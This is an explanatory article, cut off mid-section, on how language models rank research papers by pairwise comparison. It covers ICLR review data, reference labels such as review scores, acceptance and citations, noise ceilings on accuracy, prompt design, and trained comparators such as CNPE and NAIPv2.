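# Pairwise ranking of research papers by language models and the accuracy of their judgements

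## Why papers are compared two at a time

Pairwise ranking orders a collection of research papers by quality. A judge picks the stronger of two papers at a time, and a statistical method combines many such picks into one ranking. The judge can be a person, but in most recent work it is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers test an LLM judge by checking its picks against an outside record of which paper did better, such as expert reviewers' scores. Published accuracies range from close to 50%, the level of chance, to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how studies defined "stronger" and which papers they paired.

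Most of the tests use data from one conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning. How ICLR chooses papers therefore affects nearly every figure in the field.

### How ICLR chooses papers

In computer science, conferences play much of the role that journals play in other fields. Authors submit anonymous manuscripts, which the organisers send to other researchers for review. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) reports that three to five reviewers typically read each submission, most often four. Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, asks questions, and gives scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, the reviewer's own confidence and an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025, ICLR reviewers could choose an overall rating of only 1, 3, 5, 6,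 8 or 10. In 2026 the choices became 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so an average of 5.5 does not mean quite the same thing on both scales.

In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks reviewers to consider what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is. In a post on the 2027 submission rules, the ICLR chairs reduce these questions to correctness and significance. An overall rating combines correctness, which they call mostly objective though laborious to check, with significance, which they call "entirely subjective".

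Once the reviews are out, the authors answer them in a rebuttal, and reviewers may change their ratings. Kargaran and colleagues found that 23% of the ratings at ICLR 2025 went up at this stage and about 1% went down. These changes moved nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% out of that group. An area chair, a more senior researcher who looks after a batch of papers, then recommends a decision rather than simply averaging the ratings. ICLR says the recommendation is based on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and the chair's own assessment.

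A conference accepts or rejects each paper and sorts the accepted ones into tiers. Most become posters, which authors present beside a printed sheet, and a few become orals, which are talks to an audience. Some years also have a middle tier, the spotlight. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference data, lists 380 spotlights for ICLR 2025 and none for 2026 (*ICLR 2026 statistics*). In its retrospective on the 2026 reviews, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions, of which it accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408. Authors withdrew most of the others. The official acceptance rate, based on all submissions, was 27.4%, while the rate among papers that stayed in until a decision was about 39%. A fact sheet from ICLR (2026) lists 224 orals.

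During the discussion period for the 2026 papers, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organisers reset every rating to its value before the rebuttal. Comparing a judge's accuracy on 2025 and 2026 papers therefore means using ratings from two different stages of review.

ICLR became the main test material because it keeps reviews, replies and decisions on a public website, OpenReview, even for rejected papers, which Kargaran and colleagues say few other venues allow. If a conference released only what it accepted, every pair would consist of two accepted papers, and no one could check whether a judge can tell a paper that experts rejected from one they accepted. ICLR also provides a lot of data. Kargaran and colleagues gathered more than 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from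 two years alone. But because the material is public, a language model may have seen the papers, or their later reception, during its training, a problem known as leakage. Good results on machine learning papers also don't show that a judge would do well on papers in chemistry or history.

### Scores, pairs and lists

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate texts, in this case research papers. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one paper by itself and gives it a number, such as 6 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two papers and picks the stronger one. In listwise ranking, it receives several papers and puts them all in order.

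Pointwise, pairwise and listwise ranking need very different numbers of model calls. A pool of 1,000 papers needs 1,000 pointwise scores but contains 499,500 possible pairs, so studies compare only a sample of the pairs. Listwise ranking needs few calls, but a prompt can hold only so many full papers.

The case for bothering with pairs is easiest to see with human reviewers. Suppose a lenient and a harsh reviewer would rate two papers like this:

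| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 8 | 6 |
| Harsh reviewer | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two reviewers agree that paper A is better than paper B, but one always gives lower scores than the other. If each reads only one of the papers, as often happens at a conference, the harsh reviewer might give A a 4 and the lenient one might give B a 6. Sorting by score would then rank the weaker paper first. If either reviewer had read both papers and chosen the better one, they would have chosen A.

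Subtracting each reviewer's average may not fix this. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) point out that the difference between two reviewers' scales may not be constant. One reviewer's 0.2 could be equivalent to another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the other's 0.9. They quote John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), who tried to normalise reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

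Wang and Shah prove that scores can hold useful information beyond their order, contrary to what many people have concluded, and the table shows why. The two papers can go to the two reviewers in two ways. If the lenient reviewer gets A, the scores are 8 and 2, which is the right order with a gap of 6. If the harsh reviewer gets A, the scores are 4 and 6, which is the wrong order with a gap of 2. Since each reviewer privately prefers A, a wrong order can only come with a smaller gap than the right order would have had. The rule is therefore to follow the higher score more often when the gap is wide and to choose more nearly at random when it is narrow. In one version, the probability of following the higher score is (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* is the gap divided by one plus the gap. In the example, this finds the better paper 54.8% of the time, averaged over the two assignments, compared with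 50% for either guessing or always trusting the higher score. The gain is small, but it holds for any pair of scales, and it comes from information that a ranking alone leaves out.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. When one model scores every paper under the same instructions, there are no differences in leniency between reviewers, but its scores tend to bunch together. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini rate ICLR papers from 1 to 10, and most of the ratings were 6 or 7, which left many papers tied. Making the model choose between two papers prevents such ties, though the choice can still be wrong.

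### From psychology to peer review

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a model of paired comparison for judgements that have no natural unit, such as which of two crimes is more serious. In his model, the value an observer assigns to each item varies from one occasion to the next along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the observer picks whichever item has the higher value at that moment. How often one item beats another then indicates how far apart their average values are. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula that also turns wins and losses into one strength score per item. Zhang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to rank papers, as do several later studies.

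Peer review took up the idea slowly, at first by extracting comparisons from scores that reviewers had already given. Dycke, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Assisting Decision Making in Scholarly Peer Review*, trace this to a method that Cook and co-workers published in 2007. If a reviewer gives three papers a 2, a 1 and a 3, the method keeps only the order, then searches for the overall ranking that contradicts the fewest reviewers. Dycke and colleagues applied a related approach to reviews from a 2018 conference on computational linguistics. They obtained 5,109 pairs from 3,875 reviews of 1,538 papers, and trained a model on the text of the reviews as well as the scores. The reviewers had not been asked to compare papers, so the pairs rest on the assumption that people who score several papers are, at some level, comparing them.

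In 2016 NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, had its reviewers rank the papers they had read, and in 2021 ICML collected rankings alongside scores. One reason for collecting rankings was that reviewers often gave papers the same score. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of the NeurIPS data in which reviewers had given the same score to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they had read. Liu and colleagues let reviewers leave a pair unranked, because some papers are hard to compare, such as one with an incomplete evaluation and one with a narrow application. Most studies with language models do not offer this option.

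Reading time limited human comparison. Referees in the data of Dycke and colleagues reviewed about three papers each, so for almost all possible pairs, no referee read both papers. Language models remove that limit. From 2023, developers widely used them to judge other models' answers, often by comparing two side by side, and from 2024 researchers applied the method to scientific papers. Zhang and colleagues ran more than 100,000 comparisons over a pool of 7,158 ICLR submissions, which no committee of people could do. These early judges were general-purpose models that followed a prompt. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) describes the next step, a model trained specifically to compare papers, using pairs chosen to favour overlapping research areas.

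### What people use the rankings for

All this is a response to the number of papers. The ICLR chairs write that the field has more newcomers than experts, and that AI tools now let people produce "paper-shaped objects" without understanding the claims in them. For 2027 they capped submissions at 20 per author, and at one per author for papers with no author qualified to review. Despite these caps, the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra put the number of submissions for that year at 60,000 in a social media post (Hiemstra (2026)), though this figure is unofficial. He called using AI reviewers to handle them "completely insane" and suggested that conferences invite their speakers instead.

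A more modest use leaves every verdict to people and has the model decide only which papers get extra reviews. Conferences often have some reviews to spare after each paper has its minimum, but an extra review changes little for a paper that is plainly good or bad. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes using a model to rank all submissions by pairwise comparison before any human reads them, and sending the spare reviews to papers near the expected acceptance line.

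In a test of the ranking step, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made 20,000 comparisons among 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025, for about $120. Papers counted as borderline if they fell in a band centred on the acceptance line that held 30% of the ranking. Of these, 41% were also borderline by the human ratings and decisions, compared with the 30% expected from a random draw. To estimate the value of a review, the test removed one review at a time and checked whether a statistical model of the decision changed its prediction. This happened 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for the rest. With 30,000 submissions and 9,000 spare reviews, targeting would put 990 more reviews on borderline papers than random assignment would, improving about 24 decisions (990 × 0.024). The uncertainty range for the 2.4 points is 0.3 to 4.5, which corresponds to between 3 and 45 decisions. The gain is small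 but cheap, and the judge doesn't need to be very accurate because a rough ranking is enough.

Other uses are more demanding. If a research group's model can write hundreds of proposals but its staff can test only a few, an LLM judge can choose among them. Readers who cannot keep up with a literature can filter it the same way. Developers can also use comparisons to train models that propose research, rewarding a model whenever the judge prefers its proposal so that it writes more proposals of that kind. The judge's mistakes do the most damage in this last use, because training would pass on any bias the judge has, such as a bias toward longer text.

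### What to ask of an accuracy figure

All of these uses depend on how often the judge is right. An accuracy figure such as 75% can be interpreted only if the reader knows which label defines the stronger paper, which pairs were judged, and what the scoring rule was.

Whether a judge is right about a pair can depend on the label. According to Paper Copilot, ICLR 2026 accepted a paper with a mean rating of 2.5 and rejected one with a mean of 7.0. A judge that prefers the rejected paper is right if the label is the mean rating and wrong if it is acceptance. The choice of pairs determines how hard the task is. An oral is easy to tell from a paper with the lowest ratings, but reviewers themselves may disagree about two papers on either side of the acceptance line. The scoring rule also affects accuracy. A judge that always picks the first paper in the prompt is right about every pair in one order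 and wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 50% if each order is scored separately and zero if it must be right in both.

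## What counts as the stronger paper

A reference label is the outside fact that decides which paper of a pair counts as stronger. Studies have used the mean review score, the conference's decision, citations, online attention and the direct preference of an expert. The choice matters because these labels can put the same papers in opposite orders. Suppose three machine learning papers come out in the same year:

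| | Mean review score | Decision | Citations after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound paper in a small field | 7.0 | accepted | 12 |
| Flawed paper on a popular topic | 6.0 | accepted | 400 |
| Unusual paper that reviewers doubted | 4.5 | rejected | 900 |

The sound paper ranks first by review score and the unusual one ranks last. Citations reverse the order, and the conference's decision doesn't rank the two accepted papers against each other. None of the three columns records the flaw. Someone may have discovered it only after the review, and some of the 400 citations may come from papers that correct it.

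### Mean review score

The paper with the higher mean review score, which is the average of the overall ratings it received, counts as the stronger one. The difference between the two means is the quality gap. This label covers rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and events after publication can't change it.

The main weakness of reviewer ratings as a standard is that they depend on the reviewer as well as the paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analysed about 6,000 ratings from NeurIPS 2014. It split each rating into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, a fixed offset for lenient or harsh reviewers, and a remainder for the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so with the offsets removed, about half of the variation in ratings is personal opinion. *The Review Lottery* (Huang,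 2026) estimated from 134,912 ICLR reviews that the paper itself accounts for between 38% and 58% of the variation, depending on the year, with 43% in 2025.

Scores also mean different things in different fields and years, so Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *NAIPv2*, trained their model only on pairs of ICLR papers from the same year and the same cluster of similar topics.

A plain average has another fault, which is that it gives a specialist and a guesser the same weight. Reviewers state how confident they are, and NAIPv2 uses this to replace the mean with what it calls the Review Tendency Signal. The method treats each rating as a noisy measurement of the paper's true quality and draws a bell curve around it, narrow if the reviewer was confident and wide if not. It first rescales ratings to run from 0 to 1, and confidence to run from 0.2 to 1. The width of a reviewer's curve is then

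σ = 0.05 + 0.2 × (1 − *c*),

where *c* is the rescaled confidence. Multiplying the curves together gives a single curve for the paper, and the signal is its mean. Except near the ends of the scale, this is almost the same as an average in which each rating has a weight of 1/σ².

Suppose one reviewer gives a paper 8 out of 10 with the top confidence of 5, and another gives it 3 with a confidence of 3. The widths are 0.05 and 0.13, so the confident rating counts 6.8 times as much. The signal is about 7.4 on the original scale, while the plain mean is 5.5. The paper would therefore rank above a rival with two confident ratings of 6 if the pair were judged by the signal, but below it if judged by the mean.

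Zhao and colleagues tested the signal by training a model on it and measuring how well the model separated accepted from rejected papers at ICLR 2025. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.782 with the signal and 0.753 with the plain mean. But the gain depends on giving the lowest confidence a value of 0.2, which they chose by trial. The three other values they tried gave AUCs between 0.756 and 0.769, only slightly better than the mean. Huang also found that confidence adds little. Including it in the model of ICLR ratings changed the share due to the paper by at most 3 percentage points.

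### Acceptance

When acceptance is the label, an accepted paper counts as stronger than a rejected one. Some studies also use presentation tiers, so that an oral ranks above a poster. Unlike a mean of ratings, the decision also reflects the area chair's own view. But acceptance orders only the pairs with one accepted and one rejected paper, which make up 48% of all possible pairs among the papers that ICLR accepted or rejected in 2026. It also treats one of two nearly equal papers as clearly better if one was narrowly accepted and the other narrowly rejected.

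A more serious problem is that a different committee would often have decided differently. NeurIPS measured how often in 2014, when it sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions through two separate committees. For the 166 papers that completed the process, Cortes and Lawrence report these decisions:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
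| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees differed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees differed on 23.0% of them (Beygelzimer et al., 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Agreement on three quarters of the papers sounds better than it is. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed even if they had chosen at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

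κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. In 2014 the committees agreed on 123 of 166 papers, so *p*ₒ is 0.741. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and committee 2 accepted 44. If each had picked that many at random, both would have accepted 6.9% of the papers and both would have rejected 54.5%, which makes *p*ₑ 0.613. Kappa is then 0.128/0.387, or 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

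| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Difference expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The last column follows a correction by Huang, which leaves out 118 papers from the 2021 experiment that their authors withdrew from both committees. Those papers could not produce a disagreement, so including them made the process look more consistent. Without them, the two experiments give almost the same result.

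The 2014 table also shows how well a human committee would do at the task set for an LLM judge. Committee 1 accepted one paper and rejected the other in 5,289 pairs. Committee 2 made the same choice in 42% of these pairs, made the opposite choice in 9%, and accepted both papers or rejected both in the other 49%. If each of those ties counts as half right, committee 2 scores 67%.

Committees agreed more about weak papers than about strong ones. Committee 2 rejected 82% of the papers that committee 1 rejected, but accepted only 51% of those that committee 1 accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, which is a reason for caution with labels that depend on the few papers chosen for oral presentation.

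ICLR has never run such an experiment, so Huang simulated one from its public ratings. With four reviewers per paper, two simulated committees differed on 24% of the 2025 papers. The true figure is probably higher, because the same method gave 21.9% for 2021, while the real committees at NeurIPS differed on 26.6% that year.

### The noise ceiling

If the label contains errors, even a perfect judge will disagree with it on some pairs. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy such a judge could reach. It can be calculated from the correlation between two committees' scores.

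Suppose one committee gives every paper a score *X* and another gives it a score *Y*, and that the scores are normally distributed with correlation *r*. If we pick two papers at random and subtract one paper's scores from the other's, we get a difference *D*ₓ for the first committee and *D*ᵧ for the second. The committees rank the two papers in the same order when *D*ₓ and *D*ᵧ have the same sign.

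The two differences are also normal, centre on zero and correlate at *r*. After rescaling both to a spread of 1, *D*ᵧ equals *r* × *D*ₓ + √(1 − *r*²) × *Z*, where *Z* is independent noise with the same spread. A plot of *D*ₓ against *Z* is a round cloud of points, equally dense in every direction. *D*ₓ changes sign along one straight line through the centre, *D*ᵧ changes sign along another, and the angle between these lines is arccos(*r*). The signs differ only in the two wedges between the lines, which together take up arccos(*r*)/π of the circle. The rest of the circle gives

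P(same order) = 1 − arccos(*r*)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If two committees' scores correlate at 0.5, they therefore order about 67% of random pairs alike.

A judge who knew the true quality of every paper would do better, because only the committee would make errors. Suppose each committee's score is true quality plus an error, and the two committees' errors are independent and equally large. Then *r* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality, and the correlation between true quality and one committee's score is √*r*. If *r* = 0.5, this correlation is 0.71, and the formula gives 75%.

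Measured correlations put the ceiling slightly higher:

| | Correlation between committees | Second committee's accuracy | Perfect judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| NeurIPS 2014, measured | 0.55 | 69% | 77% |
| NeurIPS 2021, measured | 0.586 | 70% | 78% |
| ICLR 2025, estimated | 0.75 | 77% | 83% |

The ICLR row is less certain. It starts from Huang's estimate that differences between papers account for 43% of the variation in single ratings. Averaging *k* ratings cancels some of the personal opinion and raises the correlation between two such averages to *kρ*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the share for a single rating. With four reviewers this is 0.75. But ICLR's public ratings date from after the discussion, which brings reviewers of the same paper closer together, and the calculation treats this as agreement about quality. NeurIPS 2014 shows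 how large the error can be. If half the variation in single ratings was personal opinion, the averages of three reviewers should have correlated at 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at 0.55. The 83% for ICLR is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

"True quality" in this calculation means only what different committees would agree on. Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references. The noise ceiling would then be 100%, and a judge could reach it by counting references. A judge can exceed the ceiling through leakage, because one with access to the actual reviews could reproduce the committee's errors.

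The ceiling also assumes randomly chosen pairs. It is higher when the quality gap is wider, because errors are less likely to reverse the order of the two papers. If their mean scores are *g* standard deviations apart, a perfect judge agrees with the label with probability Φ(*g* × √(*r*/(2(1 − *r*)))), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. At *r* = 0.5, this probability is 64% for a gap of half a standard deviation, 76% for one and 92% for two.

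Some tests use only pairs with very wide rating gaps. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built ICLR pairs by first removing papers whose reviewers were unsure or divided, then keeping only the top and bottom tenth of each year by mean rating. This made the median gap 6.1 points. The accuracy ceiling on such pairs is close to 100%, so a model can score 85% on them even if the ceiling on random pairs is only 75% to 80%.

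### Citations

Citations reflect the choices of many researchers over several years, whereas a review score depends on a handful of people working to one deadline. Raw counts favour older papers and larger fields, so studies usually pair papers from the same field and period. Tong and colleagues also require a minimum difference in citations between the two papers. Matching means that a sound paper in a small field is compared only with similar papers, among which 12 citations may be a lot. But a flawed paper can still have more citations than a sound one, and a fashionable topic still attracts more citations than an unfashionable one in the same field.

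Citation counts are a circular test of whether conferences accept the right papers, because acceptance itself brings citations by giving a paper an audience and a mark of approval. Suppose a committee chose papers by lottery and acceptance doubled a paper's citations. The accepted papers would end up with twice as many citations as the rejected ones, and the committee would seem to have chosen well. For the same reason, a judge that had only learned which papers conferences accept would seem to predict influence.

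Comparing papers that received the same decision removes most of this effect. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found that review scores and citations had a correlation of 0.05 among its 414 accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. By the formula above, these correlations correspond to agreement on about 52% and 57% of pairs. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found similarly weak correlations among accepted papers, 0.15 for ICLR and about 0.1 or less for each of three years of NeurIPS. The correlations among accepted papers are weak partly because these papers differ little in score.

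Reviewers did not do much better when NeurIPS asked them directly about impact. In 2014 they also marked whether each paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers these marks correlated with later citations at 0.16. The two committees' impact marks correlated at only 0.27, about half the figure for quality scores. Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence partly reflects how clearly a paper is written.

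Some rejected papers become very influential. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 1,000 most cited of 2,365 machine learning papers that one venue rejected and another later published. The top hundred averaged 214 citations and the bottom hundred about 6, yet their mean review scores were 5.3 and 5.1. *ReviewGuard* also reports a correlation of 0.49 between reviewers' scores and citations in this group, but a correlation that strong would normally mean a much larger difference in scores between the top and bottom hundred. The sample also leaves out papers that were never published, so it can't show how often a rejection was a mistake.

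Citations are nevertheless easier to predict than review scores. Hoepner and colleagues trained a small neural network on titles and abstracts to pick the paper with the higher mean review score, and trained another to pick the one with more citations per month. Their accuracies were:

| Papers | Review score | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| All venues on OpenReview | 50.6% | 60.8% |
| NeurIPS | 58.4% | 60.3% |
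| ICLR | 59.4% | 64.8% |

Hoepner and colleagues give two reasons for the near-chance result across all venues. Conferences have different standards, so the same paper might get 60% of the maximum score at one and 80% at another, whereas a citation counts the same everywhere. Together, the conferences also cover a wider range of topics than any single one does. The advantage of citations shrinks within NeurIPS, which fits this explanation, but it does not disappear.

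Popularity probably explains some of what remains. Hoepner and colleagues note that some fields attract more citations regardless of the quality of the work, and a title and abstract reveal the field. They also found that some phrases, such as "efficient exploration", pushed the two predicted scores in opposite directions. A model can therefore predict citations more accurately without judging quality any better.

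They also compared their review-score model with people, using 200 papers from ICLR 2024. The model's predictions correlated with the papers' mean scores at 0.33, which by the formula corresponds to agreement on about 61% of pairs. The 2024 LLM reviewer from The AI Scientist, an automated research system, correlated at 0.16 (about 55% of pairs). One human reviewer, picked at random for each paper, correlated with the average of the others at 0.41 (about 64%). The human figure varies with the sample, and across all of ICLR it was 0.50 (67%).

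A model trained on one label may do poorly on another. Zhao and colleagues' earlier model, trained to predict citation impact, separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of only 0.605, compared with 0.782 for NAIPv2. The earlier model was better at predicting impact, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.46 with the true one, compared with 0.28 for NAIPv2's.

### Online attention and expert preference

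Online attention can be measured sooner than citations. The company Altmetric scores papers based on mentions in social media, news, policy documents, patents and blogs. Tong and colleagues used these scores to label 599 pairs of papers, matched by field and year, in which one paper's score was at least 96 points higher than the other's and at least double it. About a quarter of the papers they started with had no score. They caution that the score measures attention rather than scientific quality. A flawed paper can score especially high because criticism counts as attention, and a sound paper in a small field may get no mentions.

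The most direct label is the choice of an expert who has read both papers. It needs no conversion from scores or counts, and the expert may notice a flaw that the original reviewers missed. But such labels are scarce because reading two papers carefully takes hours, and they can reflect the expert's own tastes.

Authors know their own papers better than any reviewer does, but they are not impartial. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* reports a survey of authors at NeurIPS 2021, who vastly overestimated the chance that their papers would be accepted. About half also said that the initial reviews had changed their view of their own paper. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better, which is no more agreement than the formula gives for two committees whose scores correlate at 0.5.

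## How a language model compares two manuscripts

A program extracts the text of both papers from their PDF files and places it in a prompt below an instruction. The LLM judge replies with its choice, which is correct if it matches the reference label for that pair. The extracted text and the wording of the instruction can both change the result, even with the same model and the same papers.

### Preparing the papers

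Zhang and colleagues used a tool called ScienceBeam to extract each paper's title, abstract, figure and table captions, and main text. The model therefore reads a graph's caption without seeing the graph. If the caption describes a new method as clearly better than other methods, the model can't check that claim against the curves.

Epstein and colleagues gave the judge only the first ten pages of each PDF, partly to save money and partly so that it would not favour a paper for its length. In a conference paper, this usually keeps the main argument but removes the appendices, where authors often put extra experiments, the details needed to repeat the work, and the proofs a reviewer would check if they doubted a theorem.

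Showing the model only titles and abstracts takes the least computation. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* does this with its trained judge, CNPE. CNPE's input for a pair of papers averages 773 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. DeepReview, a model that reviews one full paper at a time, takes in 10,714 tokens on average.

*APRES* (2026) gives the judge a review of each paper as well as the two papers it is comparing. A model writes these reviews beforehand, using a set of criteria. It reviews each paper only once, which saves work, but if a review overlooks a serious flaw, the paper benefits in every comparison it enters.

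### The instruction and its criteria

Zhang and colleagues told the model to act as an impartial judge, in the role of an area chair at a top machine learning conference who can select only one of the two papers. They asked for two sentences on the strengths and weaknesses of each paper, with attention to novelty, significance, clarity, methodology and practical implications, followed by the model's choice. They also told the model to be very critical and not to let the authors' claims bias it.

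The instruction does not weight the five criteria, so the model makes its own trade-off when one paper is more novel and the other is clearer.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, make the trade-off explicit. They compare research proposals, mostly in quantum computing. A model scores each proposal on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The method then subtracts proposal B's scores from proposal A's and weights the differences. Leaving aside some extra rules for special cases, A wins if

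*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ > 0,

where each *x* is A's lead on one criterion and each *w* is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose manuscript A leads manuscript B by 2 points on novelty, trails by 2 on generality and ties on everything else. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and generality 0.3 gets a total of 0.8 and chooses A, while one with the opposite weights gets −0.8 and chooses B. Fan and colleagues found similar real cases where two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. A judge given an unweighted list of criteria also applies some weighting, but the prompt doesn't show what it is.

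Small changes in wording may matter less. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a long and a short version of a comparison prompt, and the AUCs were almost the same (0.655 and 0.659). But the two versions listed nearly the same criteria, so this test did not measure the effect of changing the criteria.

### Reasons before the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Zhang and colleagues have the model write the short reviews before it chooses, so the choice can depend on them. If the choice came first, the model would then write reasons to fit that choice.

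The model replies in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. The reply has a field for each paper's review and one for the choice, but none for a direct comparison. The model can therefore list the strengths of both papers and pick one without explaining why that paper's strengths matter more.

Rankings use only the model's choice of paper. Epstein and colleagues' program reads the field that names the chosen paper and ignores the rest of the reply. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give no explanation, but that model can reason before it writes its visible answer, so it may still have reasoned about its choice.

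### Forced choices and ties

All of these prompts require the model to choose one of the two papers. Zhao and colleagues rule out ties explicitly, and Zhang and colleagues ask for a binary answer. This makes every reply usable, but a slight preference is recorded the same way as a strong one.

Repeating the question may not show whether the model's choice was close. Zhang and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. At that setting, a model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt, even if it assigns that answer only a slightly higher probability than the alternative.

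Allowing ties would keep some of this information. But a model might then call a tie whenever a pair is difficult, and difficult pairs are often the ones a conference most needs to decide. Another option is to keep the forced choice and also record confidence, as Fan and colleagues did with their human researchers. They converted each stated confidence into a probability *p* and gave the comparison a weight of 2 × |*p* − 0.5| when scoring predictions. A pure guess (*p* = 0.5) therefore has a weight of 0, and a choice made with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.8.

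A single comparison is cheap in any format. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 3 million comparisons with GPT-4o mini cost about $1,350, or less than a twentieth of a cent each.

### What an abstract leaves out

An abstract is the authors' summary of their work. It may claim that a method beats earlier ones by 12%, but it usually doesn't show how carefully the authors tuned the rival methods or whether the gain held up when they repeated the experiment. Two abstracts can therefore make the same claim even if one result comes from twenty experiments and the other from a single lucky run.

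The CNPE prompt keeps Zhang and colleagues' warning about authors' claims, but a judge that sees only the abstract has little else to assess. Zhao and colleagues ask GPT-5-mini to consider technical soundness "as inferred from abstract", but an abstract provides little evidence of it.

Even so, the measured loss from leaving out the full text is small. The CNPE developers ran Zhang and colleagues' method on 634 papers from ICLR 2025, first with the full text and then with only titles and abstracts. Full text raised pairwise accuracy by 3.4 percentage points for GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and by 0.5 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both models did better with only titles and abstracts on a measure of how many good papers reached the top 20. The developers found no significant difference overall.

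In Zhao and colleagues' tests, more text made their trained model worse. Its AUC fell from 0.782 with titles and abstracts to 0.750 when they added conclusions and to 0.716 when they added introductions.

Extra text can't remove information, so the drop in accuracy with the full text must come from the model's difficulty in using a longer input. It doesn't show that the rest of a paper is irrelevant to its quality. All three models were small or inexpensive, and a stronger model might gain more from the full text. A model that judges papers equally well with or without the evidence probably isn't checking it. It may rely on the topic, the framing and the clarity of the writing, all of which show in the abstract. If so, authors could improve their chances by overstating their results.

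### Three ways to train a comparator

Developers can train a model on pairs of manuscripts with reference labels instead of prompting a general-purpose model. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model until it reproduces example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that are rewarded more likely.

CNPE, SciJudge and NAIPv2 use different labels and different training methods:

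| | CNPE | SciJudge | NAIPv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Mean review score | Citations | Review scores weighted by confidence |
| Training pairs | Similar papers and random pairs | Same subfield, similar date | Same topic cluster and year |
| Text shown | Title and abstract | Title, abstract and date | Title and abstract |
| Training | Fine-tuning on written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Fitting differences between scores to the labels |
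| In use | Reads two papers together | Reads two papers together | Scores each paper by itself |

#### CNPE

CNPE starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers wanted most training pairs to come from related research areas, because comparing similar papers forces the model to attend to finer differences in quality. They use one model to find the 50 papers closest in meaning to each paper and a second model to reorder these candidates and keep the best 25. Each pair then gets a weight of

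*w* = 2 × 25 − *r*₁ − *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the first paper's place on the second paper's list and *r*₂ is the second paper's place on the first paper's list. If one paper is third on the other's list and the other is seventh on its list, the weight is 40. The method takes the pairs with the highest weights first. It also adds random pairs, so that the model learns to compare papers from different areas.

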